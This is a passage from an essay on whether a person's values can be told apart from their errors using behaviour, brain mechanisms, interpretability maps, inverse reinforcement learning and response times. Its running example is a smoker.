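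These verdicts depend on labels, as Alice's did, and Armstrong agrees that swapping the names of two subroutines should change nothing. He imagines that an analyst would find the boundaries between the parts, then name each part by what it does on other occasions. The comparison subroutine, for example, would be the one that always calls up memories of similar objects. Even if all the names are correct, the verdicts still depend on the premise that influences on an estimate of need are errors if they have nothing to do with need, while influences on feelings may be part of what the agent wants. When a reader asked whether the feeling subroutine was then simply the agent's utility, Armstrong gave the sensible answer that it isn't, because it stands for short-term feelings, but that answer isn't in the diagram.

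Armstrong concedes that an observer who looks inside the algorithm still has to make a normative assumption. The proof that any reward function fits any policy was about planners, but each planner corresponds to many algorithms that compute it in different ways, and the proof still holds when algorithms replace planners. He hopes the assumption can be a light one, such as a rule that finds the irrelevant inputs to each part and assigns them to the planner. He admits that he has no principled reason for the rule except that it gives the right answer in this case. The sequel, *Beyond algorithmic equivalence: self-modelling*, looks for a reason in the agent's model of itself, which does not include the number.

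*Anchoring vs Taste* gives an example of such an assumption. An agent sees a film scene in which someone spins a wheel that lands on £0.01 or £100, and then says what it would pay for a bar of chocolate. On another occasion the scene reveals whether the bar contains nuts. In each case the agent offers £1 or £3, depending on what it saw. Inside the agent, a *modeller* lists whatever it treats as relevant and sends the list to an *assessor*, which also receives the film as input and sends back a price. After the wheel scene, the modeller sends only the question about the price. After the other scene, it also sends the fact about nuts. Armstrong assumes that anything the modeller leaves out is irrelevant to the agent's reward function. The effect of the wheel is therefore a bias, and the effect of nuts is probably a taste.

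A second agent offers the same prices, but its modeller passes on the result of the wheel and leaves out the nuts. Under the same assumption, the wheel's effect on the prices now counts as a preference and the nuts' effect as a bias. Armstrong accepts that conclusion, though he would not call this agent human.

So the wiring does contribute something, since the assumption gives opposite answers for two agents with identical behaviour and could not do that without facts about their insides. It also handles a case that people would argue over, the effect of a rude vendor on the price of chocolates. *Three anchorings* compares this with the effect of a random number, which nearly everyone calls a bias, and the effect of a bad taste, which nearly everyone calls a preference. On Armstrong's assumption, the answer for the vendor depends on the customer. If she takes the rudeness into account, it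 may be part of what she cares about, and if it lowers her price without figuring in her thinking, it is a bias. That may well be the best answer. But the assumption is little use to the smoker's friends. He knows that he is craving a cigarette, so his modeller would pass the craving on, and nothing would mark it as an error.

### Looking for the slot

In *An algorithm with preferences*, Armstrong describes the search for values as a change of notation. He treats an agent as a program, alg, and its values as an interpretation that rewrites the program as alg(u), where u is a slot that holds the agent's utility. Researchers who try to infer values often begin with alg(u), and so assume that the program has such a slot. Whether that assumption is plausible depends on the kind of program.

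The most promising kind of algorithm searches through possible actions and scores the result of each with a separate function. Rangel and Hare (2010), in *Neural computations associated with goal-directed choice*, describe the brain roughly this way. Their example is a hungry animal in a Y-shaped maze. One arm leads to a food it likes very much, but it has to swim to get there. The other leads to a food it likes less, on dry ground. On their account, the brain computes the value of each food, then the cost of each action, subtracts the cost from the value, and compares the results. If the foods are worth 10 and 6 and the swim costs 5, the animal chooses the food on dry ground, because 10 − 5 is less than 6.

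One could say that its utility is the value of the food, in which case it wants the better food and is too lazy to get it. Or one could say that its utility is what remains after the subtraction, in which case it dislikes swimming and has chosen well. Rangel and Hare cite evidence that the two quantities depend on different places. Damage to part of the anterior cingulate cortex impaired monkeys' choices between actions but not between pictures, and damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, did the reverse. This is good evidence that the brain handles costs separately, but a dislike of effort and a lazy planner would both be a separate quantity that the brain subtracts. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help. If the smoker skips a clinic across town because he hates the journey, pushing him to go imposes something he doesn't want. If his brain merely overcharges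 for effort, pushing him does him a favour. (Offering him a lift is a good idea in either case.)

Delay is even harder to place. Evans and colleagues put hyperbolic discounting in the planner. Rangel and Hare treat a delay as an attribute of the outcome, like its size, and argue that researchers were wrong to class it with the costs of actions. They cite an experiment by Kable and Glimcher, who scanned people choosing between immediate and delayed payments. The brain signals for delayed payments were weaker the longer the delay, and they weakened more steeply in people who were less willing to wait. An analyst who treated this signal as the person's utility would therefore count the discounting as part of the person's values.

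Finding an earlier signal without the discount wouldn't necessarily reveal the person's utility. One smoker's brain might store tomorrow's harm as 18 and halve it before comparing it with the pleasure, while another's stores it as 9 from the start. The halving could distort how much the first smoker cares about the harm, but it could equally be how his brain represents caring less about tomorrow. It seems odd for his values to depend on when a multiplication takes place.

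Neuroscientists' use of the word "value" doesn't resolve this either. The glossary in *Representations of Value in the Brain* defines value as a combination of everything that affects how desirable a reward is, including its size, probability, delay and required effort. Probability isn't part of what a person wants. If a smoker learns that cancer is more likely than he thought, a cigarette will have a lower value for him in this sense, although only his beliefs have changed. So an analyst has to remove the effect of beliefs from the signal before calling the rest utility, and then decide whether to remove the effects of delay and effort too.

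The scoring function itself may change from one moment to the next. Rangel and Hare describe a study in which people chose between foods that differed in taste and healthiness. Health had more weight in the value signal when an area at the side of the prefrontal cortex was active. If that area is inactive when the smoker lights up, his friends may say that his values failed to affect his choice, and he may say that he cared less about his health for the moment, but both are describing the same change in the weight on health.

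### A table of habits

Some learning programs never store a score for each action. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that much human and animal choice works like this. In an *actor-critic* program, one part (the critic) learns how much reward to expect in a situation, and another part (the actor) learns which action to take. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. Those weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. The critic doesn't store this either, because it keeps one figure for the whole situation.

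A set of weights like this resembles the greedy account of the smoker, one of the degenerate pairs. That account fairly describes the mechanism of an agent that runs entirely on a finished table of habits. Looking inside such an agent would confirm the useless account, and an analyst who wanted a better one would have to look elsewhere, perhaps at whatever trained the table. Even the training might not reveal a reward. *Habits without values* presents a model in which habits grow directly from repeating recent actions, with no record of how those actions turned out. If a smoker lights up after coffee because he has always done so, that part of his history would contain no reward.

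An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, described by Hayden and Niv, suggests that people do learn relative weights of this kind. People learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two other options lost more often. When they then had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing option, they tended to pick the losing one. The losing option had been the better choice in its own pair, so a table of preferences explains this result, and it would be unreasonable to conclude that people wanted to lose.

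Researchers disagree about how much of human choice works this way. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a review of theories about the orbitofrontal cortex, describes the opposing view that neurons there represent the values of the options on offer. Rangel and Hare relied on a finding that the signal for one option stays the same whatever the alternatives. Hayden and Niv reply that most studies found the opposite, such as neurons that responded weakly to an option beside a better one and strongly to the same option beside a worse one. They add that some neurons in the region fire more for better options, others fire less, and most show no relation to value. They propose a stricter test, in which two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had run it. They accept that the brain can work out values when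 it needs to, so the disagreement is largely about how often it does.

People probably act on both habits and goals. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue that researchers should study how the two interact instead of asking whether behaviour is wholly habitual or wholly goal-directed. Suppose the smoker's goal system scores abstaining at 6 and smoking at 5, and habit adds 3 to smoking. Smoking then totals 8 against 6 for abstaining, so he smokes. If his utility is the goal system's score, the habit interfered and smoking was a mistake, but if his utility is the total, he did what he most wanted.

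Calling the total his utility would make every habit something he wants. Wood and colleagues quote a complaint about a similar move in psychology, that no one can refute the claim that some goal lies behind every habit. Treating all habits as part of the planner is also a problem. People fasten their seat belts out of habit, often without consulting any goal, and few would call that interference. Treating this habit as part of the planner works only if the goal system would have favored fastening the belt, and it may have no score for that at all.

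### A score and its negative

Suppose an analyst searches a smoker's brain for the part that holds his utility and, in the best case, finds a table of scores and a circuit that reads it. One group of neurons fires 30 times a second for smoking, another fires 20 times a second for abstaining, and the circuit carries out the act whose group fires faster. This can be described in two ways. The more obvious is that the firing rates are the smoker's rewards and he chooses the largest. The other is that his rewards are the firing rates with a minus sign, −30 for smoking and −20 for abstaining, and he chooses the smallest.

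Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner so that this always works. The planner −p does with a reward function R whatever p would do with −R. Therefore

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Both accounts describe the same neurons and connections. If a surgeon makes the abstaining group fire 40 times a second, the smoker will abstain. On one account, this is because abstaining now has the largest score (40 against 30), and on the other, because it has the smallest (−40 against −30). Every other intervention can be translated in the same way, so no causal model gives a reason to prefer either account. We also can't assume that faster firing means higher utility, since some of the neurons Hayden and Niv discuss fire less for better options.

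Causal labelling faces the same limit. *Discovering Agents* (2022) gives a procedure that uses interventions to identify which variables in a system are decisions and which are utilities, and proves that the labels are correct under five assumptions. The proof applies to systems that already contain utilities. Even a correct label doesn't settle whether the utility is the variable or its negative, because replacing one with the other changes none of the causal arrows.

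The measure of how strongly a system pursues a given goal in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does not distinguish pursuing the goal from avoiding it. It compares two ways of predicting the system's behaviour: assuming that it pursues the goal with some degree of competence, and guessing at random. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because multiplying the goal by any non-zero number, even a negative one, leaves the score unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could adopt the convention of giving a negative score to a system that does worse at the goal than random behaviour would.

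For a mouse this seems unobjectionable, since wanting something is at least partly tending towards it. It works less well for people who sometimes fail. Suppose a smoker abstains when calm and smokes when craving. The goal of abstaining scores 0.13 if he is calm on three occasions out of four, 0 if he is calm on half of them, and −0.13 if he is craving on three out of four, which counts him as pursuing ill health. But his friends would not usually think that a stressful month had reversed his values. The goal "abstain when calm and smoke when craving" scores the full 0.69 however often he craves, so the highest-scoring goal is again the one the greedy account gives him.

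A convention about the sign therefore has to apply to the person as a whole and allow exceptions. One very plausible convention is that people on the whole pursue what they want, but this doesn't determine which of the smoker's evenings are the exceptions.

### Whether learning or speech can break the tie

The table of scores is also used in learning, but learning does not reveal which sign is correct, even though it is what gave Alice's h₂ a meaning. In an actor-critic program, an action that brings more reward than expected becomes more likely. If the analyst reverses the sign of the reward and of everything computed from it, actions that bring *less* of the reversed quantity than expected become more likely, and the program chooses and learns exactly as before. Only a fact outside the program, serving the same role as Bob's cards, could distinguish the two signs. Hayden and Niv describe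 a related difficulty, which they call the neuroeconomic relativity problem: there is no external frame of reference against which to calibrate a measure of value.

We could use biology to choose the positive direction, but this requires assuming that creatures want to stay alive. Food and warmth push the quantity one way and injury pushes it the other, so the direction that goes with staying alive would be positive, as everybody expects.

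What the smoker says is more useful. Suppose he says "I want to quit", and the causal model traces the word "want" to the circuits that make him seek things out. On the reversed account, this sentence is one more thing he does to achieve a low score, and every other sincere-sounding remark he has ever made needs a similar explanation. No observation rules this out, but an observer can dismiss it by assuming that he means what other people mean by "want" and that he is usually sincere.

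Armstrong makes assumptions of this kind in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, where he suggests treating certain statements in certain circumstances as roughly true reports of a person's inner model. These assumptions don't require a brain scan, since speech is behaviour, but somebody has to choose the circumstances. He thinks a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer is more likely to be truthful than an insecure employee on a stage in front of the whole office, and he admits that such judgements draw on introspection and on our own models of other people. He also mentions regret, which shows that things turned out differently from what a person expected. Regret could hardly settle the sign by itself, because an analyst who doesn't yet know which direction is good cannot tell regret from relief.

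One modest premise about the meaning of a common word is enough to settle the sign, while effort and delay need more. The smoker can readily say that he would rather be healthy than ill, but he may have no view on whether harm a day away should count half as much as harm now.

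## Whether complete causal knowledge picks out one algorithm

Alice's poker program came with its steps written out, but an analyst studying a brain has to infer the steps from its cells and connections. If several algorithms fit the same complete causal model, the analyst has to choose one before asking which part of it is the person's utility.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) begin by imagining that scientists could record neural activity in any detail and alter it with perfect precision. They cite many authors who believed that even then, good explanations of thought would be a long way off. Such explanations usually describe computations, and it takes further work to establish which computation a physical system performs.

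### Matching physical states to steps

A physical system *implements* an algorithm if some map from its physical states to the algorithm's states still holds as both run. We can get from a physical state to the algorithm's next state by letting the system run for one step and then mapping the result, or by mapping first and then applying the algorithm's rule. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call a map consistent if both methods always give the same state.

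Two different maps can pass this test on the same object. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes an electronic part with two input wires and one output wire:

| Input voltages | Output voltage |
|---|---|
| Both above 5 | Above 5 |
| Both below 2.5 | Below 2.5 |
| Anything else | Between 2.5 and 5 |

Suppose we read any voltage above 5 as 1 and anything lower as 0. Inputs of 7 and 1 volts then read as 1 and 0, and an output of 4 volts reads as 0. The part gives a 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. If we instead read any voltage above 2.5 as 1, the same output reads as 1. The part then gives a 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Both readings fit every voltage anyone could apply.

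This kind of ambiguity need not matter for values. The smoker's brain might have a part like this, with inputs that rise with craving and stress and an output that makes him smoke nothing, half a cigarette or a whole one. He smokes a whole cigarette only if craving and stress are both strong, and he smokes something if either is at least moderate. These statements correspond to AND and OR, and both are true and follow from a finer account with three levels. Shagrir grants that such an account underlies his example too, but points out that the part still implements both of the coarser ones. Even so, a friend who had the finer account would lose nothing because of the ambiguity.

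If two maps are possible, perhaps any number are. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) illustrates the argument with a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its states in the odd minutes "A" and the rest "B", and it then runs through ABABABA. Chalmers replied that this map covers only what happened in those seven minutes, while a real implementation must also behave correctly in states and with inputs that never came up. He found this requirement still too easy to meet, since a system with a clock and a dial can satisfy it for any automaton without inputs. He therefore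 added that separate parts of the algorithm must correspond to separate parts of the system, and very few objects meet that condition for a complex algorithm. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends the weaker claim that every open system matches a single run of a program over a limited time, but a causal model covers every run.

So a rock does not implement a smoker's decision algorithm. But Chalmers accepts that most systems implement more than one automaton, and that the one we use to describe a system may depend on our purposes.

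### Counting the algorithms in a small network

Artificial neural networks are programs built from layers of simple units, each of which combines weighted signals from the layer before. Researchers can read and alter every unit, which makes it possible to count how many algorithms fit a network. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check the candidates one by one. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

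There are many ways to compute XOR. An algorithm could check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Or it could check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and answer 1 if it finds either. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could contain.

In one of two searches, they deleted units and connections from the network in every combination and kept the 85 remaining pieces, or *circuits*, that still computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units consistently as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

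In the other search, the researchers started from two candidate algorithms and tested them by copying activity from one run of the network into another. Suppose the hypothesis is that certain units hold the answer to "is at least one input 1?". The researchers record those units while the network runs on the inputs 0 and 0, then paste the recorded activity into a run on 0 and 1. According to the algorithm, the answer is now "no", so the network should output 0 instead of 1. Both algorithms passed every test of this kind, and altogether there were 159 ways of matching their steps to the network's activity with a perfect score.

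As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Méloux and colleagues did not count a reading as new if it only swapped 0 and 1, so these counts do not include the problem of the sign.

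The circuit figures probably overstate the difficulty. A piece that can compute XOR after the rest of the network is removed may not be the piece the intact network relies on, and someone with a complete causal model would know about the rest. The swapping tests are harder to dismiss because they kept the network whole, but they still allow an algorithm to ignore some units. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for anything an explanation leaves out, though nobody has shown that this would leave only one algorithm.

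### Maps that do the computing

Networks often spread one piece of information over many units. Researchers therefore let the map recombine the units before matching them to steps, just as a position can be given in terms of north-east and north-west instead of north and east. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that solved a matching puzzle. No single group of its units corresponded to a step of the expected algorithm, but the steps appeared once the researchers recombined the units by rotating the activity. Rotations are *linear* maps, which only add, subtract and rescale.

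Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task then passes the swapping tests on any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- For each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activity that would produce it.
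- The network has room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The activity in a layer identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would answer after any swap, and produce activity that makes the network give that answer. The map then carries out every step of the algorithm, so the network need not carry out any of them.

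Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. They used a network with three layers of 16 units, which had to say whether two pairs of items were either both matching or both mismatched. Before training, when its weights were random, the most complicated map already made the network agree with the expected algorithm in over 80% of tests. They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on finishing a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. The maps scored nearly perfectly even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all, so those maps clearly do not describe how the models work.

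The language-model maps scored low on names that had not appeared in training, which was a useful warning sign. A map that has memorised its examples may fail on new ones, so success on new cases is some evidence that a match is genuine. On the matching puzzle, though, the maps did succeed on new cases.

### Restricting the maps

An obvious response is to allow only simple maps. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a chosen class of maps, and point out that neuroscientists commonly use linear ones. The usual justification is that if a weighted sum can extract some information from a group of cells, the cells downstream can probably extract it too. Sutter and colleagues found that throughout their largest model's training, the scores of linear maps followed its real ability, while complicated maps scored almost perfectly. They were inclined to take this as support for linear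 maps but could not justify it formally. Researchers have also found small networks that store information in ways no linear map can recover, so allowing only linear maps would miss some of the information that networks store.

Linear maps can also appear to reveal a rule that a model does not follow. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that makes a verb singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman". The language model they tested did not follow this rule. But one pattern in its activity distinguished male from female subjects, and an unrelated pattern controlled whether the next verb was plural. A linear map combined the two patterns, and swapping activity along the combined pattern made the model behave as though it followed the rule.

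A more plausible case was the "carry the one" step, which researchers had proposed as part of how a language model adds two-digit numbers. Experimenters found this step with a nearly identical kind of map, but when they deleted the two dimensions of activity that the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, but this is strong evidence that the model was not using those dimensions to add. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to read a brain, because one causal test revealed what another had missed, and a person with a complete causal model could run every test.

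### Simplicity and tolerance

Another response is to choose the simplest algorithm that passes. This is a stricter requirement than when an observer has only behaviour, because a short algorithm must also get the effect of every intervention right. Méloux and colleagues still doubt that simplicity is enough. In their experiments it did not single out one explanation, and they question dismissing a completely different algorithm because it has one more node. The same question would apply to June Ku's preference for the most compact account of a person.

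Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They hold that a network contains one underlying explanation of its own behaviour, and that a proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activity layer by layer. This standard would exclude an algorithm that merely gives the right outputs. But the complete record of activity is unique only because it leaves nothing out. Saying that a person "wants to be healthy" requires summarising that record, and there may be several good summaries.

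Or we could accept several explanations, so long as they all predict and control the system equally well. Physicists do this with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same experiments (Méloux et al.). They can use whichever is more convenient, but the smoker's friends can do the same only if the explanations agree about what he wants.

### Brains and values

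The counts from these experiments do not carry over to brains. The networks had a handful of units and usually a single job. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, and then levelled off, so a brain that does thousands of things with the same cells might have fewer explanations. But part of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Sutter and colleagues' theorem may not apply to brains either. It concerns networks in which signals travel in one direction and every layer preserves every difference between inputs, whereas brains are noisy, have many loops, and probably discard a lot of information. The theorem also covers only swaps of activity that some input could produce. A complete causal model would predict the effects of any activity,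 which might rule out some of the false matches.

A causal model of the brain lists what depends on what, but it doesn't specify which maps from brain states to an algorithm's states are allowed, so a separate rule is still needed. Whether this leaves a person's values undetermined depends on how the remaining algorithms differ.

Often the difference between two algorithms doesn't matter for identifying values. The hungry animal in the maze could subtract the effort of swimming from the value of the better food and compare the result with the value of the other food (10 − 5 against 6). Or it could compare the difference in value between the foods with the difference in effort (4 against 5). An intervention might or might not tell these algorithms apart, but in both the animal likes one food more and counts the swim against it. At the other extreme, Shagrir argues in *Can a brain possess two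 minds* that Chalmers's conditions would allow one physical system to have two entire minds, which could presumably want different things.

An intermediate case is more troubling. Suppose one group of cells in the smoker's brain holds the pleasure he expects from a cigarette, 10, and another holds a net score, 1, and he smokes whenever the net score is above zero. Subtracting the score from the pleasure gives 9, the weight he gives the harm. We can therefore describe the same cells as holding pleasure and harm, and say that he smokes whenever the pleasure is larger. A linear map converts each description into the other without losing information, and both give the right result for any intervention, provided we translate the intervention too. Geiger and colleagues discuss a logic circuit with the same structure and ask whether a system that implements one version should count as implementing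 the other.

A rule against recombining groups of cells would favour the description that uses the net score, but it would also have missed the steps in the network that solved the matching puzzle. The choice of description also affects what looks like a mistake. If the smoker's brain is described in terms of pleasure and a net score, it contains no figure for harm that could be too low. If it is described in terms of pleasure and harm, it contains a harm of 9 where the full damage is 18, and an analyst who thinks that tomorrow's health should count as much as today's will say the smoker underestimates the harm by half.

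## What interventions, counterfactuals and response times can identify

An observer who cannot tell the smoker's values from his errors can watch him in new situations, measure how he reaches a decision, or change something inside his brain and see what he does next. Each of these rules out some explanations of his behaviour, and there are theorems about how much new situations and response times rule out.

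### New situations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Researchers usually assume they know how the agent plans, for example that it plans perfectly. Even then, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

Some sets of values differ only in their units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent that scores four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 with one that scores them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If both plan perfectly, they behave identically in every environment, because adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by the same positive number never changes which action is best. An observer loses nothing by ignoring this difference, which is like the one between dollars and cents.

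Other reward functions differ in ways the smoker's friends would care about. Suppose he is craving a cigarette, looks only one hour ahead, and gives the next hour 0.9 of the weight of this one. Smoking will leave him calm for the next hour, and abstaining will leave him still craving. On the *enjoyment account*, the cigarette is worth 5 to him and nothing else matters. On the *relief account*, he dislikes the cigarette, which is worth −4, but a calm hour is worth 10. Smoking then totals 5 on the enjoyment account and −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5 on the relief account. Abstaining totals 0 on both accounts, so his behavior is the same.

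Any reward function has such alternatives. The recipe is to attach an arbitrary number Φ (a *potential*) to each situation and change the reward for taking action a in situation s to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × (the expected Φ of the next situation)

where β is the weight on the next period. In the example, β is 0.9 and Φ is 10 for calm and 0 for craving, which turns the enjoyment account into the relief account. The smoker now gets Φ for being in a situation but pays for it one step earlier, at exactly what it is worth to him then, so the change cancels out whatever he does. This is called *shaping*. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the result for a planner that usually picks the better option and sometimes a worse one, with known probabilities. The economists Magnac and Thesmar had established it in 2002, along with the converse: in a fixed environment,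 two reward functions lead this planner to the same behaviour only if they differ by shaping.

Economists often remove the ambiguity by fixing the score of one action in every situation. For example, a model of when to replace bus engines could fix the score of replacement by taking the cost of a new engine as given. Kang describes fixing a score this way as a normalisation that doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is reasonable if the smoker's surroundings stay the same. But fixing the score of abstaining at 0 in every situation assumes the enjoyment account, because on the relief account a calm hour is worth 10 even if he doesn't smoke.

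A new situation can show which account is wrong. Suppose the smoker wears a nicotine patch that will keep him calm for the next hour whether or not he smokes. On the enjoyment account, smoking is still worth 5 and abstaining 0, so he smokes. On the relief account, smoking is worth −4 + 9 = 5 and abstaining is worth 9, so he abstains.

Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who could rearrange the environment at will could find a perfect planner's whole reward function, apart from its units, with a small number of experiments. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the smoker is indifferent between a permanent cough and a gamble with a 30% chance of serious illness and a 70% chance of full health, the cough scores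 0.7 on a scale where illness is 0 and health is 1. Each choice halves the range in which the score could lie, so ten choices fix it to within a thousandth.

Real experimenters have less power, but they can still learn a lot by varying what they control. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in a maze of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. Moving the walls helps, because an agent that takes the shortest route to its favourite square doesn't reveal how much it values a smaller prize along the way until a wall forces it to choose between them.

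Observers can also compare several agents who have the same rewards but live in different environments. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this sometimes identifies the rewards up to a constant, but no number of agents is enough if the environment contains variables that their actions cannot affect. For instance, a smoker's choices can't show how much he enjoys sunny days, because he can't affect the weather.

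Beliefs are another obstacle, even if the observer knows both the planner and the rewards. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI system that picks the treatment it expects to help most patients. It has learned that treatment A helps two patients in five and treatment B three in five. Then it meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that agree on everything the system has seen so far. In one, B now helps four of these patients in five and A only one; in the other, A helps four and B only two. The observer knows the system's goal and that it plans well, but cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

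Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the system in more environments narrows the range of choices it might make. But its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice if the system knows only that something in its surroundings has changed, and not what. The same is true if the observer can't see what the system is trying to achieve and assumes nothing about it. If the observer assumes, for example, that the system agrees with the medical test about at least 90% of the patients the test shows to be well, past behaviour again limits the possible choices, though less than when the observer can see the goal.

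Looking inside the system could show which model of the disease it uses. Similarly, a complete causal model of the smoker's brain could show what he believes about cigarettes. That would be progress, since many mistakes are false beliefs. It would be harder to learn what he wants, because all these results assume that the agent plans well, or plans badly in a way the observer already knows.

Without that assumption, new situations don't help. Suppose the smoker puts on the patch and abstains. This fits the relief account if he plans perfectly, but it also fits the enjoyment account if the patch dulls his mind and he forgets to do what he would most enjoy. Each new situation only adds to the record of what he would do, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even the complete record, his whole policy, rules out no reward function. Assuming that he has the same planner everywhere is not enough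 either. A smoker with all his rewards reversed, who always aims for the lowest total, would take the same route as he does through every maze. Amin and Singh also note that no number of experiments can exclude an agent to whom every state is worth the same, since anything it does is optimal. They set this case aside because people usually study agents that they believe to have goals. That is reasonable, but the experiments don't show that the agent has goals.

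### Response times

A policy leaves out how long the smoker takes to decide. Suppose he faces the same choice on 100 evenings, smokes on 60 and abstains on 40. These frequencies don't show which option he prefers on average, because his feelings may vary from evening to evening. If smoking is better by 1 unit on each of the 60 evenings and abstaining is better by 4 units on each of the 40, abstaining is better by 1 unit on average.

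Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, model each choice as a fixed difference in utility between two options, plus noise that averages zero. The person chooses whichever option has the higher utility once the noise is added. If the noise can have any shape, how often someone chooses each option is no evidence of which has the higher utility on average. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that the noise is symmetric, but that can lead them to the wrong conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, a person chooses between 1 unit of money for certain and a 5% chance of 20, and their attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next. They choose the safe option 60% of the time, although the gamble has a slightly higher utility on average.

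Response times can replace the assumption of symmetry. Let p be the probability that the person chooses x over y, and let p be above ½. Let F_x(t) be the share of x-choices that the person has made by time t, and F_y(t) the same for y-choices. Theorem 1 of the paper implies that x has at least as high a utility as y, whatever the shape of the noise, if at every time t

F_y(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F_x(t)

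The smoker chooses to smoke (x) with p = 0.6, so the factor is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If he makes 30% of his decisions to smoke within one second, he may make up to 45% of his decisions to abstain within one second. Over 100 evenings, that is 18 of his 60 decisions to smoke and 18 of his 40 decisions to abstain. The condition therefore requires that, for any time limit, he decides to smoke within the limit on at least as many evenings as he decides to abstain within it.

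The proof relies on people deciding faster when the gap between the options is larger, so the decisions he makes within one second are those with a gap above a certain size. If smoking is ahead in the count at every time, gaps above any given size favour smoking at least as often as they favour abstaining. The average gap, which equals the difference in utility because the noise averages zero, therefore cannot favour abstaining. In the example where abstaining was better by 4 units on 40 evenings, he would make those 40 decisions faster than the 60 decisions to smoke. Smoking would then not be ahead at every time, and the observer would rightly draw no conclusion.

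The link between speed and the size of the gap is a *bridging assumption*, which connects something an observer can measure to something they can't. The observer only needs to know that larger gaps lead to faster decisions, not exactly how speed depends on the gap. The evidence for this is good. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, and longer to choose between colours that they rate about equally. A common explanation is that the brain accumulates evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead, which takes longer when the options are nearly equal.

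A quick choice doesn't always show a strong preference. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, repeat an old example in which somebody chooses between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. The choice is quick because it is easy, not because the person cares a great deal about a dollar. They also warn that people may make instinctive and considered decisions by different procedures, which could take different amounts of time however strong the preference. This is a worry in the smoker's case, because people can act quickly out of habit without a strong wish to do so.

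Preferences inferred from response times predict behaviour. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used two datasets of choices between gambles and predicted choices they had left out of the analysis. If someone quickly chooses gamble A over a reference gamble, and slowly chooses gamble B over the same one, the method predicts that this person will choose A over B. It correctly predicted 76% of choices in one dataset and 72% in the other, compared with at most 60% and 59% for the standard methods. The method assumes symmetric noise, because the version of the theorem without this assumption sometimes gives no answer.

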